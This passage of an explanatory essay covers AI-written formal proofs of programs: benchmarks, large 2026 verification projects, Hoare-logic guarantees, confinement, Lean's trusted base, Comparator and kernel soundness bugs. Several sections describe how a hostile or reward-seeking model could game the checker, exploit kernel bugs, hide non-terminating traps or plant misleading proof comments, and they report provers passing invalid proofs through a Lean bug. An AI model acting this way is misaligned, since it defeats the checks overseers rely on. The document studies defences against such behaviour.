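A burden also can't be calculated for a task where the model never finds a proof, which was common in mid-2025. Dougherty's prototype did not work well with the best models of the time, and he hoped that later ones would do better. Engineers working on larger proofs had similar experiences. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much less effective. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*,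 written when the coding agent Claude Code was new, reports that it was surprisingly good at using proof assistants. It could complete many complex steps by itself, but an expert still had to manage the project.

### Filling in the missing invariants

The benchmark DafnyBench tests almost exactly the skill needed to verify loops. It contains 782 Dafny programs that had working proofs before their invariants and assertions were deleted. A model receives each program with its specification and has to write enough invariants and assertions for Dafny to accept the file. The model may not change the precondition or postcondition, or tell Dafny to assume something without proof.

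| System | Year | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in the original DafnyBench paper | 2024 | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 2026 | 68.5% |
| DafnyPro | 2026 | 86.2% |
| AxDafny with GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 88.9% |
| AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 92.7% |

AxDafny, the system built by Breen and colleagues, lets a model try up to 20 times, returns Dafny's error messages after each failure, and keeps notes on lessons from earlier attempts. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds. For some failed conditions, Dafny can also supply a concrete counterexample, which helps show whether the program or only the proof is wrong. The 2024 systems also received error messages, but they needed several attempts to do what a model could do in one by 2026. DafnyPro depends on a library of hand-picked hints, and without it the score falls to 76.2%.

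Writing the program as well as the proof is much harder than writing the proof alone. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny specifications, each requiring both a program and a proof. AxDafny solved 56.4% of them, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. AxDafny solved 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

They then ran the verified programs on the competition's own tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. None of the others gave a wrong answer, but 83 were too slow and 6 used too much memory. This was partly because the Python code that Dafny generates runs slowly, and partly because of the programs the models chose to write. The specifications didn't mention speed, and a simple, slow program is often easier to prove correct than a fast one. Requiring proofs may therefore lead to slower programs as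 well as higher token use.

### Larger proofs

*lf-lean* (2026), from Theorem, a company that develops AI for software verification, moved from single programs to a body of definitions that build on one another. Theorem had models translate all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, the first volume of the Software Foundations textbook, from Rocq into Lean. For each statement, a tool generated a theorem that the translation was equivalent to the original, and the models had to prove it. People reviewed the general definition of equivalence once, so they didn't have to write a specification for each statement.

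The models completed 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Six very hard statements blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest.

Size was the main obstacle. When a model tried to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, each extra dependency cut the number of successes to about a third, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. The researchers therefore gave the models the translations that had already been proved, so that only the new piece was left to do. Hoare's sequence rule makes the same approach possible in imp, because once c1 has a proved triple, the rest of the proof can use that triple without referring to the code inside c1.

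Theorem estimates that the job would have taken people 2.75 years, with three months for the translation and two and a half years for the proofs, and so reports a 350-fold saving in human labour. It based the proof estimate on a survey of earlier projects, in which the median was 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, the textbook's 6,000 lines of statements would take roughly two and a half years, but the 25,000 lines of Lean in the translation would take nearly ten. The 15 hours also exclude the work of building the tool. The saving is clearly very large, but nobody has measured it precisely.

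The project also allows a rough check on Dougherty's figures. In total, the models wrote 7 million lines of proof and 1.5 million lines of Lean, including lines they discarded or duplicated. The ratio of 4.7 is a little above the top of his range, though his range is for costs rather than lines.

In October 2026, Theorem and Anthropic applied the approach to software in real use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs by Claude about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which check whether a program crashes on huge numbers of generated inputs. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), reports that the researchers turned 239 of these tests into theorems. A passed fuzz test shows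 that the program did not crash on the inputs tried, while a proof of the corresponding theorem shows that it exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and the work took a few weeks.

The standard comparison is seL4, the first operating system kernel with a formal proof. According to Barrett and colleagues, it took more than 20 person-years, and its specification and proof run to about 480,000 lines. The new proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per test. The average proof is therefore longer than seL4's, but it establishes much less, because the seL4 team proved that their kernel does what its specification requires and not merely that it doesn't crash. Comparing the years of work on seL4 with the weeks spent on the new proofs is therefore uneven.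 Still, an expert's time no longer limits the length of a proof.

Proofs about compiled code are long partly because each machine instruction does so little. They also depend on the type of processor. Anthropic's proofs assume RISC-V, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, illustrates the difference with the routine that compares two pieces of text. A simple version compiled for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the version Leip's team had to deal with on x86 has 316 and 45. The team began in mid-September 2026, using frontier models under expert guidance. By 30 October it had published a Lean proof covering every run of a small x86 program under Linux, from launch to exit. The proof assumes one particular processor and several other conditions.

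Google DeepMind followed on 10 November. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. They say the proof is more than three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes, in *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), reports about 6.5 million lines and adds that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

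Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people used to ask how to prove a property and now ask which properties still can't be proved. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, see the bottleneck moving to specifications and to the models that represent the software in the proofs.

### From mathematics to software

Much of the investment in AI proof-writing has gone into mathematics. Computer scientist Max von Hippel writes in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026) that most companies in the field expect to solve mathematics before turning to software. He thinks they could be right, but that training for mathematical olympiads might not improve software verification fast enough.

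There are good reasons to doubt that AI's success in proving mathematical theorems will carry over to software. A mathematical theorem usually has a short statement and a proof that needs an original idea. A software proof tends to use elementary steps, but the statement contains a formal description of the whole program, so the difficulty is keeping track of an enormous amount of detail. The company Theorem adds that software proofs have many more dependencies and rely more on working through cases by brute force. Mathematicians can also draw on Lean's library Mathlib, whereas almost every theorem about a program is new. Barrett and colleagues are building a similar library for computer science.

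Proofs about programs also have to be redone more often than proofs of theorems. A theorem needs only one proof, and people will wait weeks for it. A programmer changes the specification many times during a project, and each change may invalidate the proof. If a new proof takes a day, few programmers will put up with the delay.

The argument about size has weakened in 2026, because mathematical proofs by AI have turned out to be huge as well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, which must have required much the same bookkeeping as a large program. Claude, a general-purpose model, also produced the proofs for the 123 libraries. Keles notes that Harmonic, one of the companies that started with mathematics, now verifies C programs and hardware designs. A model that is good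 at either mathematics or software is now usually good at both. This doesn't show that training on mathematics caused the skill with software, since the models also learned from vast amounts of code.

The argument about changing specifications and waiting times has held up better. The large projects each proved a fixed set of properties over days or weeks, and none had a user who changed the requirements every hour. This problem hardly matters for programs as short as those in Dougherty's prototype. Dividing a larger program into pieces, each with its own triple, helps because a change inside one piece leaves the other proofs intact as long as that piece's triple stays the same. A change to the triple can still spread to every piece that relies on it.

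### The dual-use objection

Training models to write programs with correctness proofs also trains them to code. A commenter on von Hippel's essay asked whether the research might therefore do more harm than good, by making possibly misaligned agents better at coding and so more capable in general.

The essay suggests how this could happen. Von Hippel recommends using formal methods tasks for reinforcement learning, because software can easily check the results. Theorem makes the same argument and expects this training to improve capabilities rapidly. A model that practises against a proof checker gets precise feedback on every mistake in its code, and there is no reason the resulting skill would be limited to tasks that require a proof. Searching for proofs also turns up bugs. Claude found some in the open-source libraries that had gone undetected for years, and these are as useful to an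 attacker as to a maintainer.

Von Hippel replied that he shared the concern. But he expected AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years, perhaps much sooner, and was unsure whether it would be any good at formal methods by then. He therefore thought he might as well work on formal methods, to give people some chance of using them to control AI. He added that he might be "disastrously wrong" and asked for counterarguments.

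His reply assumes that coding skill will arrive whatever he does, but that skill at proof may come too late without help. The second assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are developing proof-writing with far greater resources. A small group of outside researchers can therefore do less harm, and also less good, by training better provers. The objection applies less to research on more reliable checkers, which adds little to a model's ability to program. Tools for writing specifications fall in between, because an agent with a clearer specification is also more likely to write the right program.

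## What an accepted output guarantees

Suppose Lean has accepted the model's proof and the surrounding software has released the program c. The user can now argue from three premises:

1. *The checker accepts only real proofs.* If Lean accepts a proof of a theorem, the theorem is true.
2. *The theorem is the user's triple.* It is {P} c {Q}, with the P and Q that the user wrote and the c that the user received.
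3. *The program runs as its formal meaning says.* The program that runs is c, and whenever the machine starts c in a state s and stops in a state s′, the rules of imp also take s to s′.

The conclusion is that from every starting state satisfying P, any final state satisfies Q.

The first two premises imply that the triple is true. If a run on the real machine starts in a state s satisfying P and stops in s′, the third premise implies that the rules take s to s′. The triple therefore applies to this run, so Q holds of s′.

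The first two premises imply a mathematical fact about c, and the third connects that fact to a physical machine. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP* that a proof applies only to a formal model of a system, so it can't by itself establish anything about the system people use. For example, some attacks change a memory cell without writing to it. They make the conclusion false by making premise 3 false, but the proof remains valid.

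Testing also rests on a premise. According to Murray and van Oorschot, the premise behind fuzz testing is that the program in use will never reach a state it did not reach in the tests. This is almost certainly false for any substantial program. The premises behind a proof are far more plausible. Premises 1 and 3, which concern the checker, the language and the machine, hardly change from one task to the next, so careful work on them benefits every later output.

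Only premise 2 needs fresh attention each time, and the part a person has to read is usually short. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a brief statement but a proof too long and intricate for most people to check. The same is true of software. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, wrote in 2009 that it takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", so that attackers and reviewers have to look at the assumptions instead (quoted in Murray and van Oorschot). But a formal statement can still be hard to read. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

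The argument does not depend on the model's training, motives or ability, so it would be the same if a random text generator or a hostile programmer had written the program and proof. *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), an attendee's notes on a talk by Dougherty, lists among the advantages that nobody has to trust the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The guarantee therefore holds even if someone has secretly tampered with the weights.

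The model's ability still matters in practice, because the premises have to hold for anything it might submit. A checker bug that only a very strange proof can trigger is unlikely to mislead honest mathematicians. It is much more dangerous if whoever writes the proof is looking for it, and a more capable model is more likely to find it.

### Programs that never end

The conclusion covers "any final state", and there may not be one. The imp of the earlier examples has only natural numbers, but the version in the textbook chapter *Completeness of the Hoare rules* also has negative ones. Consider this loop:

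```
while x ≠ 0 do x := x − 1
```

The loop counts down to 0 and stops if x starts at 3, but it never stops if x starts at −1, because x goes on to −2, −3 and so on. The triple with precondition `true` and postcondition x = 0 is still correct, and very easy to prove. With `true` as the invariant, the loop rule gives x = 0 at the end without using the starting value of x.

If the user demands total correctness, the model also has to supply a decreasing quantity, as in the adding program. The value of x works if x starts at 0 or above, but the precondition `true` doesn't ensure that. Either the user has to strengthen the precondition to x ≥ 0, or the model has to write a different program, such as `x := 0`.

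Under partial correctness, a hostile model could also choose when its program fails to terminate. It could write a program that returns the larger of two numbers but loops forever when x = 48,213,907. Lean would accept the proof because the program never returns a wrong answer. Requiring total correctness prevents such a loop, which could do as much harm as a wrong answer if other software is waiting for the result.

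### Time, memory and energy

Even a total-correctness proof doesn't show how long the user will have to wait. The earlier program that adds x to y in steps of one always ends, but with x = 10¹⁸ and a billion passes per second, it takes about 32 years. The program `z := x + y` satisfies the same triple and finishes in one step.

No choice of precondition P and postcondition Q can distinguish two programs that differ only in speed. The rules of imp record only which final state each starting state leads to, so two programs that terminate from the same starting states and reach the same final states satisfy exactly the same triples, for both partial and total correctness. Triples cannot limit memory or energy use for the same reason. Because triples leave out speed, 83 of the verified competition programs in Breen and colleagues' experiment could be correct but too slow.

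One remedy is to change the rules so that they also count steps, which lets the postcondition set a limit. The proof then covers the number of steps but not how long each step takes. An easier remedy is to stop any program that runs for more than, say, a minute. This doesn't affect a partial-correctness guarantee, because a program stopped this way has no final state that could violate Q.

Memory limits are more delicate, because it matters what the machine does when it reaches them. Hoare illustrated the options with a tiny machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose such a machine runs `x := x + 1` with x = 3, and the postcondition says that x must have gone up by one. There are three possibilities:

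- The machine gives up, so there is no final state and the partial-correctness triple stands.
- It leaves x at 3, the largest number it has, and the postcondition is false.
- It goes back round to 0, and the postcondition is again false.

In the last two cases the machine doesn't follow imp's arithmetic, so premise 3 fails. A real computer can therefore satisfy partial correctness despite its limits, as long as it stops when it runs out of space. For total correctness, premise 3 must also include the claim that the machine reaches a final state whenever the rules lead to one, and no real computer can do that for large enough numbers.

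### What a rejection means

A rejected proof doesn't show whether the program is wrong or the model just failed to find a proof. The program may also be right but impossible to prove correct.

The last possibility arises even for `skip`, the program that does nothing. The triple {true} skip {B} is true exactly when B holds in every state, so a system that could prove every true triple could also prove every truth of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no system whose proofs a machine can check proves all the true statements of arithmetic and no false ones.

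Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, asked whether Hoare's rules add any failures of their own. He first proved that the rules for his small language never lead to a false triple. This mattered because published rules for procedure calls usually contained technical errors, as did earlier versions of his own paper. He then showed that the rules can prove every true triple if a proof may use any true statement of arithmetic without proving it. Logicians call this *relative completeness*.

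The proof in *Completeness of the Hoare rules* uses the *weakest precondition* of a program `c` and a postcondition Q. This is the assertion that is true in exactly the starting states from which `c` either never ends or ends in a state satisfying Q. For a sequence `c1; c2`, the proof uses the weakest precondition of `c2` as the assertion between the two commands. For a loop, it uses the weakest precondition of the whole loop as the invariant.

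The language of assertions must be able to express these conditions. It isn't obvious that it can when a program has loops, because a run can pass through any number of states. Gödel had found a way to encode a list of any length as two numbers, n and m. The items are the remainders when n is divided by 1 + m, 1 + 2m, 1 + 3m and so on. For example, the countdown 2, 1, 0 becomes n = 56 and m = 2, since dividing 56 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves 2, 1 and 0. An assertion can then describe a whole run by describing two numbers. This encoding needs multiplication. Cook notes that if the language has only addition, it can't express all the invariants, so some true triples have no proof, even though an algorithm can decide whether any assertion is true.

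Lean can express the weakest precondition directly, so the model always has an invariant available. But it must then prove that P implies the weakest precondition, which restates the original triple. Relative completeness means that the model has all the rules it needs, but it doesn't help the model find the proof.

The user also couldn't avoid the problem by replacing Lean with software that judges programs without proofs. Under Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. Software that always gives a verdict and never passes a bad program must therefore fail some good ones.

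A well-known open problem gives a concrete example. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in modern terms, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The following program looks for an exception, with the words in the test standing for a longer piece of imp:

```
n := 4;
while (n is the sum of two primes) do n := n + 2
```

The program c stops only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so the triple {true} c {false} holds exactly when the conjecture is true. To get Lean to accept the triple, a model would have to prove the conjecture, which nobody has done. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, got Lean's kernels to accept a theorem that looked like the conjecture, but only by deliberately writing a much weaker statement.

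The difficulty can also come from the specification. Suppose the user asks for a program that sets z to 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and to 0 if it is false. One of the programs `z := 1` and `z := 0` is correct, but no one can currently prove which.

Dougherty thinks a program like the Goldbach search is bad code that no reviewer would approve. That seems right for ordinary software. A programmer who can explain why a program works already has the outline of a proof, so when Lean rejects a correct program, the model probably failed to find a proof that exists.

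The user can sometimes learn more by asking the model for a counterexample, which is a starting state that satisfies P and leads to a final state that violates Q. Every false triple has one, and if a computer can evaluate P and Q, the user can confirm a proposed counterexample by running the program. If the model finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the user still doesn't know whether the triple is true.

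### Lampson's confinement rules

Dougherty calls the prototype "formal confinement", which suggests a further guarantee. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the *service*, on private data. The service can harm the customer by failing to do what its owner advertised or by leaking the data to its owner. The confinement problem is to prevent such leaks.

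Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Others are not. The service might encode data in the bill, or alternate between heavy and light use of the computer so that another program can read the message from changes in the system's speed. Lampson proposed five rules:

- *Memorylessness*: the program keeps no information from one call to the next.
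- *Total isolation*: it calls no other program.
- *Transitivity*: if total isolation is impractical, any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well.
- *Masking*: the caller determines everything that the program feeds into legitimate channels, such as the bill, and into *covert* ones, such as its effect on the system's speed, which nobody meant to carry information.
- *Enforcement*: the supervisor, now called the operating system, makes sure that what enters the covert channels matches the caller's specification.

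Dougherty says that imp is so restricted that it meets these rules "almost for free". But whether a program meets the memorylessness rule depends on how the user runs it. Lampson's example of a memoryless program is a procedure that uses no global variables and none that keep their values between calls, whereas every variable in imp is global. A model could add `m := x` to its program for finding the larger of two numbers, and the postcondition, which mentions only z, would still hold. Another program by the same model could then read the old value of x from m if the user ran it without clearing the state. Setting every variable except the inputs to zero before each run prevents this with almost no extra work.

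As a mathematical language, imp automatically satisfies total isolation because it has no command for calling another program, so transitivity has no calls to apply to. On a real computer, however, Lampson counts any transfer of control that a program causes as a call. An imp program can cause the operating system to move data in and out of memory by building up large numbers, or to divide time between programs by looping for a long time. The user therefore has to trust the operating system and the software that runs imp.

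Masking is harder to satisfy. The final state goes to the caller, so it isn't a leak in Lampson's sense, and a user who owns the computer receives no bill. But the user can't use P and Q to control the running time, because a triple can't specify it. The slow adding program makes one pass for each unit of x, so anyone who can time it can estimate x.

A proof in Lean can't enforce limits on covert channels, so the machine has to. It could, for example, hold back every result until a fixed time. Lampson suggested slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk activity. He recognized that this could be expensive, and that a customer willing to accept some leakage might prefer to only limit how much information the channels can carry.

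Dougherty's remark is therefore accurate for imp on paper, where programs have no observable running time, provided each run starts with a clean state. When imp runs on a computer, most of the difficulty lies in the exceptions that the word "almost" allows for.

An imp program is just as confined without a specification or a proof as it is with both, so the proof contributes nothing to meeting any of these rules. The proof addresses the other injury on Lampson's list, a service that doesn't do what its owner advertised. Lampson thought this had no general technical solution "short of program certification", and a proved triple is such a certification. If the language gained files and network access, the same kind of proof would still prevent wrong answers, but nothing would replace the protection against leaks that imp had provided.

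### Confining the model

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Roman Yampolskiy (2011) extended Lampson's problem from programs to AI. He defined the *AI confinement problem* as keeping an artificially intelligent entity in an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a *confinement authority* has authorized the exchange. This definition covers information going in as well as out, whereas Lampson wanted to stop data from getting out to a program's owner. The danger in Yampolskiy's version also comes from the AI itself.

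Dougherty presents his prototype as a restricted version of this problem, with the user as the confinement authority and P and Q as the terms of the authorization. In his newsletter, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), he describes his work as "keeping AI in a box". However, the guarantee at the start of this section is about the program the model writes. The model itself is not an imp program, so none of imp's restrictions apply to it. It runs on ordinary servers, where it reads specifications, receives error messages from Lean and produces large amounts of text.

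Confining the model therefore takes separate measures, because a checked interface limits it to proved programs only if it has no other way to send output. The model must have no network access except to the checking software, and its rejected programs and failed proofs must not reach anyone they could influence. The model can write anything in a comment, because Lean ignores comments and no triple restricts them. An engineer who reads a failed proof to see what went wrong may also read a comment written to persuade or mislead.

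A user can rely on a proved program even if the model that wrote it has unrestricted internet access, just as Necula's code consumer could rely on proved code from an unknown sender. But the model must not be able to alter the checker, the theorem or the released file, because then premise 1, 2 or 3 could fail. Protecting these three components is a much smaller task than confining a highly capable AI indefinitely. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy considers indefinite confinement unlikely to be possible, but hopes his confinement protocol will at least give researchers more time.

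## Whether the check can be trusted

Each premise of the guarantee depends on software, definitions or hardware that could be faulty. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to mean what it says. For imp programs checked in Lean it has eight parts, listed here from the kernel outwards:

- *The kernel.* If it applies one of Lean's rules wrongly, it may accept a proof of `False`, from which a proof of any other statement follows. The rules themselves must also be free of contradiction.
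- *The permitted axioms.* A contradictory axiom does the same damage as a faulty kernel.
- *The imported definitions.* The theorem about the larger of two numbers mentions `Triple` and `State`, which other files define. If one of those files defined `Triple` as a statement that is always true, every program would pass.
- *The surrounding proof-assistant software.* It turns the user's text into the formal statement that the kernel receives, runs the proof script, stores the results and displays the verdict.
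- *The formal meaning of the language.* The rules of imp have to match the way imp programs really run.
- *The compiler*, or an interpreter, which gets the machine to carry out the program.
- *The runtime*, which is the support code that manages memory and input while a program runs.
- *The hardware*, together with the operating system.

A fault in the kernel, the axioms, the definitions or the surrounding software can let a false triple pass the check. Even when the triple is true, the program may give a wrong answer if there is a fault in imp's rules, the compiler, the runtime or the hardware.

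Mathematicians have fairly good grounds for trusting the logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate set theory into a type theory much like Lean's, and back. The translation back needs extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that type theory would therefore imply one in ordinary mathematics slightly extended by those assumptions.

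The definitions vary more in length. Those for imp fit on a page or two, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The article's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt *honest* if it is meant to produce a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes. It calls code *malicious* if the code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and it counts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever the AI's motives.

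Malicious proofs need more precautions because a Lean file is also a program. Lean lets users define their own notation and tactics, and it executes this code while building the file. The code could change how Lean interprets the theorem, or tamper with the computer before the kernel has checked anything. Any later check on the same computer would not be very reliable. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can access, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

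An AI can get a false proof accepted without bad intentions. If its training rewards every proof that passes, it also rewards those that pass because of a fault in the checker. For example, a participant in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), recalled that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a language model trained to write Lean, turned out to be invalid. They relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that sometimes let an unfinished proof through without a warning. The bug was outside the kernel, and listing the axioms behind each proof would have exposed it.

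### Lean's levels of checking

The reference manual sets out four checks of increasing strictness:

| Check | What it does | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | Show that the kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | The authors of all imported files, including their axioms and any unfinished proofs |
| Printing the axioms | Lists every axiom the theorem relies on, directly or through imports | The honesty of those authors |
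| lean4checker | Reads the stored proofs and runs them through the kernel again | That nobody has corrupted the stored files, the computer or the meaning of the statement |
| Comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox and compares its theorem with the user's own copy | The kernel, Lean's logic, the sandbox, Comparator itself and the user's copy |

The list of axioms also shows whether a proof uses *native evaluation*, in which compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. This is much faster, but the proof then also depends on the Lean compiler being correct, and neither lean4checker nor Comparator can check such a proof.

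The Lean Language Reference says the blue ticks are sufficient for everyday work. It recommends Comparator only for high-risk situations, such as competitions with large prizes. Using a checked interface is also high-risk, because the interface is meant to handle unreviewed proofs from an AI that may try to mislead the user.

### Comparator

The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes a *challenge file*, in which the user states the theorem and writes `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party supplies a *solution file* with the same theorem and a real proof. A settings file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms the solution may use, normally the three standard ones.

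Comparator builds both files in sandboxes and exports each as data: a list of definitions, statements and fully explicit proof terms. It then checks that everything the challenge's statement depends on is the same in the solution, down to the definitions in imported files. Finally it looks for forbidden axioms and runs the exported solution through the kernel. If all this succeeds, it guarantees that each listed theorem in the solution

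1. proves the same statement as the challenge,
2. uses no axioms except the permitted ones, and
3. has a proof that the Lean kernel accepts.

The guarantee depends on six assumptions. The user must control or trust the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's configuration. The user must not have compiled the solution, or any other hostile file, on the same computer before the check, because that file might have altered the challenge. The sandbox and export programs must be installed, and code must not be able to escape the sandbox. The kernel must be correct. The user must not run Comparator from a privileged account. The documentation adds that the sandbox relies on the operating system and the hardware.

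A mathematician can write out the whole statement in advance, but a Hoare triple in a checked interface contains a program that the model has yet to write. In Dougherty's protocol, the software receives the program before the proof, so it can copy the program into the challenge file. Comparator also offers *definition holes*, which let the solution fill in a definition that the challenge leaves blank. In one example from the documentation, the solution must supply a number and a proof that it exceeds 37, and the tool accepts 38.

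According to the documentation, many such challenges can be gamed, so somebody has to check what the solver put in the hole. In the earlier task of setting z to 1 or 0 according to whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, the model could define its program as "`z := 1` if the conjecture is true, and `z := 0` otherwise". Lean's standard axioms make this a legitimate definition of an imp program, and it is easy to prove correct. But nobody could run it, because nobody knows which of the two programs it is. Submitting the program as text prevents this, since the text has to spell out one particular program.

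### Independent kernels

Comparator can also pass the proof to nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote separately in the programming language Rust. The user then needs only one of the two kernels to be correct. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, had 36 checkers by December 2026, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a fault or a limitation that developers can investigate.

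An adversary needs only one invalid proof that every kernel in use accepts. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and both Lean's official kernel and a second kernel, nanoda, accepted it. Leonardo de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the official kernel lacked a check on one kind of type definition. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug. Its developers had already fixed the bug, but the proof was checked with a week-old version. Lean's developers corrected the official kernel an hour after receiving a clear report.

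In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) sees the episode as evidence against independent checking. He knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. He compares storing proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car that fails along with the first. He prefers an older design in which only the kernel's own functions can create a theorem, so the system never has to store a proof.

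De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. He also reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found more mistakes in Lean's kernel by searching it with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and that nanoda caught all of them. No one had used these mistakes to pass off a false theorem, but they count against Paulson because they show that a second kernel can stop errors that the official one would miss.

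Stored proofs also let the user of a checked interface export a proof and check it elsewhere without running any code that the model wrote. Under Paulson's preferred design, rechecking a theorem means running the proof script again, so the safety of the check depends more on the language the script runs in.

Extra kernels help only if they make different mistakes. In July, the checker lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the official code.

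### Verified kernels

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes three ways to protect a proof assistant from its developers' mistakes: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Tests are weak here because bugs tend to be in cases the developers never thought of. The checker it presents, Lean4lean, is a reimplementation. It is also a candidate for verification, because Carneiro wrote it in Lean and can therefore use Lean to prove theorems about it. It can check the whole of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

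To verify the checker, Carneiro first defines Lean's type theory mathematically, with rules for when an expression has a given type, and then proves that the checker's functions follow those rules. The paper completes these proofs for some representative functions. The work exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel, which developers then fixed. The largest gap in the theory concerned *inductive types*, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their elements, as imp's commands are built from assignments, sequences and so on. The July 2026 bug was in the handling of these types, and De Moura says that finishing this part of the proof would have revealed it.

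Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, took a different approach that summer and had a complete proof by the autumn. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) presents the result, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, set theory contains a model of them, meaning a structure in which they all hold. `False` holds in no structure, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel and also answers doubts about Lean's logic. Con-leche loses no speed, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

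Several things remain to be trusted. The theorem assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program could also have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the kernel into Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's. The check is also partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. Running the other kernels on that proof reduces this concern.

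Lean now includes nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a single command runs them all inside a sandbox. De Moura warns that this arrangement won't scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that some Lean users propose.

### Robustness against an adversary

Von Hippel and Dougherty argue that proof assistants are not *adversarially robust*, meaning that they can't be relied on to withstand someone trying to fool them. An AI might adopt an axiom that doesn't suit the user's purpose, hide a trick in code that extends the proof assistant, or find a bug that lets it prove `False`. One reader replied that the weakness came from a lack of effort by Lean's developers, not from any fundamental difficulty, and that the kernel had no known holes.

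The claim about the kernel was soon outdated by a burst of kernel bugs in 2026. The claim about effort has held up well. In December 2025, Rute wrote that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for adversarial situations, that Comparator was at best in beta, and that he didn't know whether anyone used it. Less than a year later, Comparator handled unwanted axioms and hidden tricks, and con-leche had a proof covering the kernel bugs. The proof was possible because a kernel is small and its job is precisely defined. No one could prove a comparable theorem about a human reviewer, or about a second AI that reads the code and gives an opinion.

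Some people suggested removing Lean's extension features, since the July bug could be reached only through them. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker can also write the stored files directly or modify memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad proof however it gets there.

The behaviour of current AI systems is a weaker reason for confidence. Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. But AI systems that can find kernel bugs on request could also find them unasked, and nobody will fix a bug within the hour if only the model has found it. A user who adopts a checked interface because the model may be untrustworthy can't rely on it not to exploit the checker. Such a user should run the verified kernels routinely, on a machine the model can't reach.

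### The Riemann hypothesis proof

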